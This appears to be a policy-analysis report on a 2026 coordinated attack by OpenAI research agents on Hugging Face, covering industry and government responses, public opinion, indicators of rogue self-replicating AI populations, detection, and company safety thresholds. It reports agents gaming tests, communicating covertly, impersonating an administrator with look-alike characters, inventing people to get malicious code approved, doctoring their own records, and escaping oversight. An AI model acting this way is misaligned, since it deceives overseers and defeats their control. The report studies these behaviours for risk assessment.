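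*Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes OpenAI's new rules. The company now trains frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Staff must write a safety case, an argument from evidence that a model is safe enough. They must also review the model before employees may use it and again before release.

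Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, says the wider debate entered "the public consciousness" in the second week of September, about eight weeks after Hugging Face's disclosure. An Anthropic employee set it off by resigning and publicly warning of possible doom. The attack had given people a reason for alarm, but it became a national argument only through the work of investigators, the resignation and an essay by the head of a rival company.

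That essay was Amodei's, published on September 12. He admits that the attack is easy to dismiss, because nobody was hurt and it did little economic damage, but wants every leading AI company to behave as if it had happened to them. Amodei calls his aim "pacing the frontier", which is also the name of a public letter that the essay links to. He does not want companies to stop training models. He wants them to take enough time to make each model safe, and to let outsiders confirm that they have done so. His plan has three steps:

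1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access as employees. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, and they report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other is doing.

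Anthropic immediately committed to the outside evaluators. Amodei warns that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support, probably because competition law restricts deals between rivals to hold back products. The evaluators have a precedent in countries where government supervisors already work in banks' offices.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when campaigners first called for a pause, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how later ones might fail. He compares studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers could use an extra year or two to study these problems directly. This is a good answer to the complaint that a pause only delays the danger, but it assumes that companies would spend the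 time on safety research rather than preparing the next model.

Amodei's rivals quickly supported him. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed on the need "to pace the frontier" and promised access for outside evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Berkowitz notes that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centers. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, asked for a national law that would require tests of frontier models and let the government block unsafe ones. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya replied that Amodei was arguing for ending open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic.

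On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree to limit how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They suggested measuring this by how well a model predicts text. On December 4, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to work with them but objected that companies could easily game the measure. The leading companies therefore agreed on the idea of a limit within weeks but still disagreed about what to measure after almost three months.

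### Promises and legal duties

None of these steps had placed a new legal duty on an AI company by December 5. The pauses did change OpenAI's behavior, and stopping its largest training runs for 11 days must have been expensive. But OpenAI decided when each pause would begin and end, and it can rewrite its own rules. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, an improved version of the model it had promised to slow down. Anthropic could also withdraw the evaluators' access if its priorities or finances changed.

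Governments responded mostly with statements. On November 9, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signers promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) reports that on November 23 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year.

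California went further when it sued OpenAI on November 16. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026). Unlike the statements, the lawsuit could force OpenAI to pay or to change its practices. But it applies existing law, and a judgment could take years. A lawsuit also needs a defendant, and if a population of open-weight agents attacked a hospital, the only company the state could sue might be one that had published a model months earlier and had no contact with it since.

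A larger obstacle to a new federal law is President Trump, who opposes slowing AI development because he fears that China would gain an advantage (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). In Kingdon's terms, a solution exists, but the political leader whose support it most needs does not want it.

### The dispute over what the attack meant

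Cotra considers the July attack a major warning. Six months earlier, the typical reported case was a single agent that edited a test to make it pass, or opened a file of answers. By comparison, the coordinated attack seemed to her more than halfway to an AI takeover that starts inside an AI company. This is an impression of how quickly behavior is changing, and two points in time are too few to establish a trend. She has a stronger argument that there may be no later warning as clear, because future agents may hide from people better than these did and companies may fix only the symptoms they can see.

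Misra and Guerrero-Saade put most of the blame on OpenAI. Misra told Ortutay that security in the closed test environments was "extremely lax" and that the agents communicated because training had rewarded them for it. OpenAI's report supports part of this. The company trains its agents to talk to one another, and 93% of the tasks they discussed on the message board were among the hardest 22%. OpenAI found that the agents behaved worst when they had a task that might be impossible and a very large allowance for reasoning. A company could prevent some of this behavior by checking its tests before running them.

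But OpenAI also found that "significant unintended communication" increased sharply during training, according to Forlini. So training produced behavior that the trainers had not asked for and did not notice in time. Even if Misra is right about the cause, that is not reassuring, because AI companies will keep training agents with rewards they have not fully thought through.

The charge of negligence is also compatible with Cotra's warning. If a leading AI company failed to contain its most capable agents and needed a week to learn what they had done, others might do the same with stronger agents. The two readings differ mainly in the remedies they suggest. If carelessness was the problem, companies need better-isolated computers and faster alarms. If agents are becoming more inclined to work together against their instructions, companies also need time to find out why, and better containment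 would give them only some of that time.

Techdirt, a technology policy blog, objects to the word "rogue" because it makes software sound human, but still treats the incidents as serious. Techdirt describes how agents on the German wiki imitated an administrator's username by replacing one letter with an almost identical Cyrillic one. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, an agent invented several people to get malicious code approved, and when someone challenged it, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Techdirt also reports in its headline that increasingly concerned researchers are calling for a slowdown.

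The technology writer Andrew Sharp rejects both. Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, says that the agents' behavior did not emerge unexpectedly, that safety organizations described it too dramatically, and that the consequences were "exceptionally limited". Sharp also points to earlier alarms. In 2019, Amodei and other researchers then at OpenAI considered the language model GPT-2 too dangerous to release, and it now looks harmless.

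This record is a good reason to doubt Amodei's dates, but it has little bearing on what the agents did in July, which investigators worked out from transcripts, not a forecast. Sharp can also imagine agents that escape, run on small cloud companies' computers and pay for them with scams. Sharp compares them to kudzu, a fast-spreading vine, which is close to the nuisance view. Sharp doubts that such agents would have malicious plans, or that people would be unable to do anything about them.

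Sharp's irritation is some evidence that people get used to warnings. Each alarm that passes without a catastrophe makes the next one less believable, even if the danger has grown. Researchers who want people to act on a warning therefore have a practical reason to say how confident they are and which events would prove them wrong.

### Public opinion before and after

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 55% of Americans in March 2026 expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% in April 2025. In September, after the attack, the figure was 53%. That difference is within the March survey's 3.3-point margin of error, so opinion had not measurably changed since March, and the large increase came before the attack. However, the question is about daily life, and someone could become more afraid of rogue agents without changing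 their answer.

Polls on the pace of AI show no surge in concern either. In May, 71% of Americans told YouGov (2026) that AI was developing too fast. In late September, after the attack and Amodei's essay, 64% told AP-NORC the same, according to Ortutay and Sanders. The two organizations use different samples, so the lower figure does not show that concern fell. Many people were already worried. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in June, a share that had hardly changed since 2023.

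Some surveys did find growing concern. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, but only 29% of Republicans, called the risks of AI very serious in a poll from September 18 to 21. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals with this worry rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. That change took place over three years, too long to attribute it to one attack. The growing gap still counts against the alarm prediction, because an outbreak is less likely to lead to a law as widely supported as the Oil Pollution Act if the two parties disagree about whether it was serious.

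Many of the proposed rules are popular for now. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Nearly half (47%) wanted American companies to slow down, and 30% wanted them to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI rather than stop it. About eight in ten told AP-NORC that it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control.

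This support does not yet put much pressure on politicians. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters that ended on June 3. In it, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Repeating the question about priorities would test the alarm prediction better than asking more questions about worry, because people who think AI may kill everyone but vote on other issues have already gotten used to the idea.

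Many Americans also distrust the people who warn them about AI. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and AP-NORC found that about four in ten trusted neither party on AI. More people worried about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents acting on their own (33%). An outbreak started on purpose might therefore alarm people more than an accidental one, even if the agents did the same damage.

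### What the record so far supports

The record supports the prediction that incidents short of a disaster would alarm AI companies. The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody, yet it helped persuade the heads of competing companies to call for a slowdown. Separately, OpenAI stopped its largest training runs after a research model gained only limited internet access. But the companies' response consists of promises they can take back, and they are competing for a great deal of money.

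It is too early to judge how governments have responded to the Hugging Face attack. After the Exxon Valdez spill, Congress took 17 months to pass a law, even with a long-prepared policy and no opposition from the president. Seventeen months after the Hugging Face attack will be December 2027. The public was already worried before the attack and stayed about as worried after it, which fits neither prediction well.

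The attack was also an unusual test. It was easier to act on than a real outbreak would be, because the culprit was known, admitted responsibility and let outsiders read its records. But it was easier to ignore, because it did little damage and was over before the public knew about it. A rogue population on the internet might have no known owner, but it would still be active while people argued about it, and each new victim would put it back in the news.

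Even a strong political reaction could come too late to prevent growth. In the growth calculation, one agent becomes a population of 60,000 in about six months, roughly a third of the time Congress took to act on the oil spill. During those months, defenders would have to rely on the laws, teams and technical controls they already had. OpenAI's 35-second stop would not help, because it works only on OpenAI's own computers.

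An outbreak is most likely to frighten people when clumsy agents damage something important before they are well established. Agents that hid well and avoided powerful victims would give people much less to react to. A government that waited for a shock before preparing would therefore be relying on the most dangerous population to be careless too.

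## Signs that would show a growing threat

Governments could act before a shock only if they noticed a rogue population while it was still small, so they would need to decide in advance what to look for. The most useful signs are those we would expect under the growth view but not under the nuisance view. Survival alone is a weak sign, because botnets also last for years. A population that saves money month after month, or returns to its old size after a takedown, is harder to explain under the nuisance view.

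### Eight things to measure

| Sign | Who could see it | Latest public reading in 2026 | Would support the growth view | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival without a human sponsor | Cloud companies, investigators | No known case | Months on computers the agents obtained themselves | Outbreaks end within days |
| Income earned and kept | Banks, cryptocurrency analysts | $0 in four test runs | Savings grow for several months | Agents with newer models still lose money |
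| Number of agents | Security companies able to recognize copies | No count | Several doublings in a row | Numbers level off early |
| Recovery after a takedown | Police, cloud companies | No takedown to learn from | Back to the old size within weeks | The population stays small or disappears |
| Capability lag of the models found running | Anyone who captures a copy | No copy captured; the best open-weight model trails by about three months | Agents switch to each new model within days | Agents keep running old models |
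| Coordination across separate groups | AI companies, website owners, volunteers | About 1,200 agents on one message board, all started by OpenAI | Groups with different founders share money or plans | Groups ignore or sabotage each other |
| Movement onto unpaid hardware | Owners of the machines, security companies | A worm in a closed test spread to 20 of 33 machines | Agents take machines faster than owners clean them | Owners clean machines faster than agents take them |
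| Harm per incident | Victims, insurers, hospitals | No deaths and little economic damage in the July attack | The worst incidents become more severe each year | Losses stay like those from ordinary cybercrime |

The last two columns are judgments, since there are no agreed cut-offs. Most of the 2026 readings are blank or come from experiments, because nobody has publicly identified a rogue population to measure. Harm is the easiest sign to see, but it may come last, after a population has built up money and machines.

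The length of time AI agents spend loose on the internet can be a misleading measure of the threat. *Politico* reported that OpenAI's agents were loose for more than four days during the July attack, according to the forum thread *Agentic-AI/LLM 'misbehavior' or 'going rogue'*. But the agents depended on OpenAI's computers throughout, so the duration doesn't show how long they could have survived without a sponsor.

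### Who is watching

AI companies can see how customers use their models, and some publish what they find. Sabin reports that in September, researchers at Google and Anthropic described several new cases of state and criminal hackers automating attacks with swarms of agents. Such reports are useful for learning about new methods, but they are weak evidence of trends because a rise in cases could mean more attacks or better detection. They also omit anyone who has switched to an open-weight model.

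Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report may leave out the 30 days before publication, and Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that the August 2026 report covers events only up to July 15. That was the day before Hugging Face disclosed the July attack. In the three months between two reports, a population that doubled every nine days could grow from one agent to about a thousand. In its examination of the August report, the blog rud.is (2026) also notes Anthropic's admission that its after-the-fact internal monitoring doesn't cover all employees or all usage on sensitive computer clusters.

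Volunteers have found activity that the companies had not disclosed. In early September, Reuters reported that thousands of agents had used the German-language wiki. Within hours, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, was sharing further sites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that he had his own AI agent search for odd names and phrases the agents reused. He belongs to Swarmchasers, an online group that says it has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class.

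Most of these finds consist of a handful of posts, and in most cases nobody knows who ran the agents. The counts also differ. The researchers added 10 sites to their original report, while *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) gives a minimum of 12. At that point OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki, though it promised a framework for disclosing similar events. The volunteers' method is fast and takes few resources, but it works only once someone has a sample to match. A population running another model might use quite different names and phrases.

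Cloud companies could notice customers who rent computers but never behave like people or ordinary businesses. None of the large companies appears to publish a regular count of AI agents without an identifiable owner. Even a rough count would be more useful than another list of incidents, provided the companies counted the same way each quarter.

Government institutes mostly publish what models can do in tests. The UK AI Security Institute also reported in August that agents in its own tests had acted online without permission, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Its openness about this makes its other results more credible, but tests of models cannot show how many agents are running unsupervised elsewhere.

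METR has a similar limitation. It decided to concentrate on general autonomy and the ability to adapt rather than prioritize a separate evaluation threshold for rogue replication, according to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*. This is a sensible use of a small staff, since an agent that can do long tasks by itself can probably also do much of the work of replication. But METR's regular figures therefore measure how capable a rogue population could be and don't show whether one exists.

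Victims may currently be the best at detecting intrusions. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the security think tank IST, notes that Hugging Face found the July intruders largely with its own AI-based defenses. IST ran two exercises in 2025 about losing control of an AI inside a leading company, and concluded that monitoring and response lagged well behind what models could do. IST also describes a scale of warning levels from 0, for normal operation, to 5, for a fundamental breakdown of control. A common scale would help companies and governments compare incidents once someone has reported them.

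Public tallies are less reliable. OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* describes a count of 698 incidents, including cases of agents deleting their owners' emails. The count was drawn from public transcripts rather than company logs. A fivefold rise in such a count could come from more agents, more misbehavior or more people posting about it. The best guess on the *Rogue AI Agent Tracker*, a website that scores news and research items, was that agents would become self-sustaining on August 16, 2026. That date passed without public evidence that they had.

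### Self-replication in the companies' safety rules

A company that treats self-replication as a threshold for stricter safeguards has to keep testing for it, and outsiders may then see regular results. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI currently uses self-replication as such a threshold.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, made autonomous replication a trigger for ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards against model theft and misuse. The company replaced the trigger with a "checkpoint" on October 15, 2024, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Reaching the checkpoint would lead only to further evaluation and faster preparation of safeguards. Anthropic explained that the abilities it originally had in mind did not justify ASL-3.

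By May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defined the checkpoint as the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. It mentioned autonomous replication only as an example of another ability that might deserve attention. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy as Version 3.0. Version 3.4, in effect since July 8, has four thresholds, none of which is about self-replication: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research.

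Live in the Future's *AI Self-Replication Jumped from 6% to 81% in One Year* argues that the companies relaxed their rules almost exactly as the ability improved. Anthropic's dates don't fit this well, because it removed the automatic trigger seven months before it released Claude Opus 4, the model that scored 6%. The change also reduced protection only slightly, since Anthropic now applies ASL-3 to its most capable models because of the weapons risk. The bigger loss is that the public may not find out when a model can replicate itself. Live in the Future says no jurisdiction requires AI companies to disclose this, so a company can decide whether to publish such a result.

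Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, lists "self-exfiltration and autonomous operation" among eight ways in which Claude Opus 4.6 could contribute to a catastrophe, and Anthropic kept the category in its April report on Claude Mythos Preview. The February report rates this route's potential for catastrophic harm as low compared with most of the others. According to the report, there is also a substantial chance that an escaped model would shut down because it ran out of money or made technical errors. But even a failed attempt to operate independently could leave the model's weights on a badly protected server, where criminals might steal them.

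The February report also argues that the benefit of catching Claude trying to escape might outweigh the damage if it succeeded. Like the hope that an outbreak would serve as a warning shot, this argument depends on someone noticing. Anthropic thought it only "more likely than not" that its monitoring would detect a failed escape. Its judgment about money also applies to a model from February, so it needs to be retested with each new model.

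OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework on April 15, 2025, according to Fortune (2025). *Updating our Preparedness Framework* places "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" among its Research Categories, areas that could cause severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria for Tracked Categories. Live in the Future treats this as a downgrade, while some experts in Fortune's article praised the new framework for putting more emphasis on replication. Both reactions are understandable, because OpenAI named the danger explicitly and promised to develop tests for it, but did not make releases depend on the results.

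OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), so its rules may change again. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document, has risk tiers for "loss of control", a broader heading that could include self-replication. If OpenAI published a test result for each new model, under any heading, outsiders would regain most of the information they have lost.

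### A criminal's operation that looks autonomous

Agents that break into computers may be under human control even when an investigator sees no human involved. Criminals have good reasons to stay out of sight, and their agents can work for days between instructions. Self-spreading software can also have people behind it. Sabin mentions a worm, built by researchers at the company Calif with help from AI models, that could pass from one WeChat account to the next without anyone clicking on anything. A victim would see no sign of the people who had made and launched it.

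An AI with an innocent owner can cause the same confusion. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes Australia's first known autonomous AI hack, which began when a man asked his AI assistant to book a sold-out fitness class. The assistant chose to hack by itself, but its owner could have switched it off.

False alarms could easily outnumber real cases. Suppose criminals run 1,000 swarms of agents for every rogue population, and investigators wrongly judge one swarm in 50 to have no owner. The investigators would report 20 false populations for each real one. Tracing how the agents' income is spent is probably the best check. If it pays only for more computing, a human owner is less likely, although a patient criminal might also reinvest everything for a year. The evidence would be stronger if the agents kept running and spending for months after police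 had arrested everyone connected with them.

Investigators who counted criminals' swarms as rogue populations would make the growth view look stronger than it is. Those swarms already earn money, move onto stolen machines and recover from takedowns, so investigators would fill in half the table with things people had done.

### What a quiet year is worth

The fact that nobody has found a rogue AI population does not prove that none exists. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, has said that it "isn't obvious how many rogue AIs there are today" (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Rogue AI Agents wreak havoc as concern grows at OpenAI*, 2026).

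A year in which nobody finds a rogue population is evidence that none exists, and its strength depends on how likely people were to find one if it did. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a rogue population exists, and that people would have a 50% chance of finding it within a year. In 100 such cases, a population would exist in 20, and people would find it in 10 of those. They would find nothing in the other 90 cases, but a population would exist in 10 of them. After a year without a discovery, the estimate should therefore fall from 20% to 10 in 90, or about 11%.

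If p is the estimate before the year and d is the chance of detection, the estimate after a quiet year is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

| Estimate before the year | After it, if d = 10% | If d = 50% | If d = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 18% | 11% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 47% | 33% | 9% |

A year without signs of a growing threat should hardly change anyone's mind if detection is weak, but it should nearly settle the question for someone already doubtful of the threat if detection is strong.

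Further quiet years are weaker evidence than the first if some populations hide better than others. If the chance of detection were 50% every year, a second quiet year would lower the estimate from 11% to 6%. Suppose instead that half of all possible populations are clumsy, with a 90% chance of detection each year, and half are careful, with a 10% chance. The average is still 50% in the first year, so the estimate again falls to 11%. The second quiet year then lowers it only to 9%, because almost any population that escaped notice in the first year is careful. New populations could also start, and a 10% chance that someone founds one in the following year would raise the estimate from 11% back to 20%.

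Finding no rogue agents is stronger evidence against a large population than against a small one. Suppose each agent has a one in 1,000 chance per year of exposing the whole population. Within a year, people would have a 10% chance of finding a population of 100 agents, a 63% chance with 1,000, and near certainty with 10,000. Someone who initially saw a 20% chance that a population of a given size existed should lower that estimate after a year without a discovery, to about 18% for 100 agents, 8% for 1,000, and almost zero for 10,000. These figures assume that agents make mistakes independently. Copies of one model may not, so a large population might stay hidden longer than the calculation suggests.

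Nobody has measured d, the chance that security staff would find an existing rogue population within a year, but researchers could estimate it much as METR tested Anthropic's defenses, by having someone play the intruder. They could rent computers for harmless agents that imitate a rogue population, tell only a few managers at each cloud company, and count how many of these groups the ordinary security staff found. If the staff found four of 20 planted groups in a year, d would be roughly 20%. A year in which they found no real rogue population would then lower a 20% estimate of the chance that one exists to about 17%. The test would be reliable only for populations that behave like the planted ones, so the researchers would have to include some designed to hide as well as possible.
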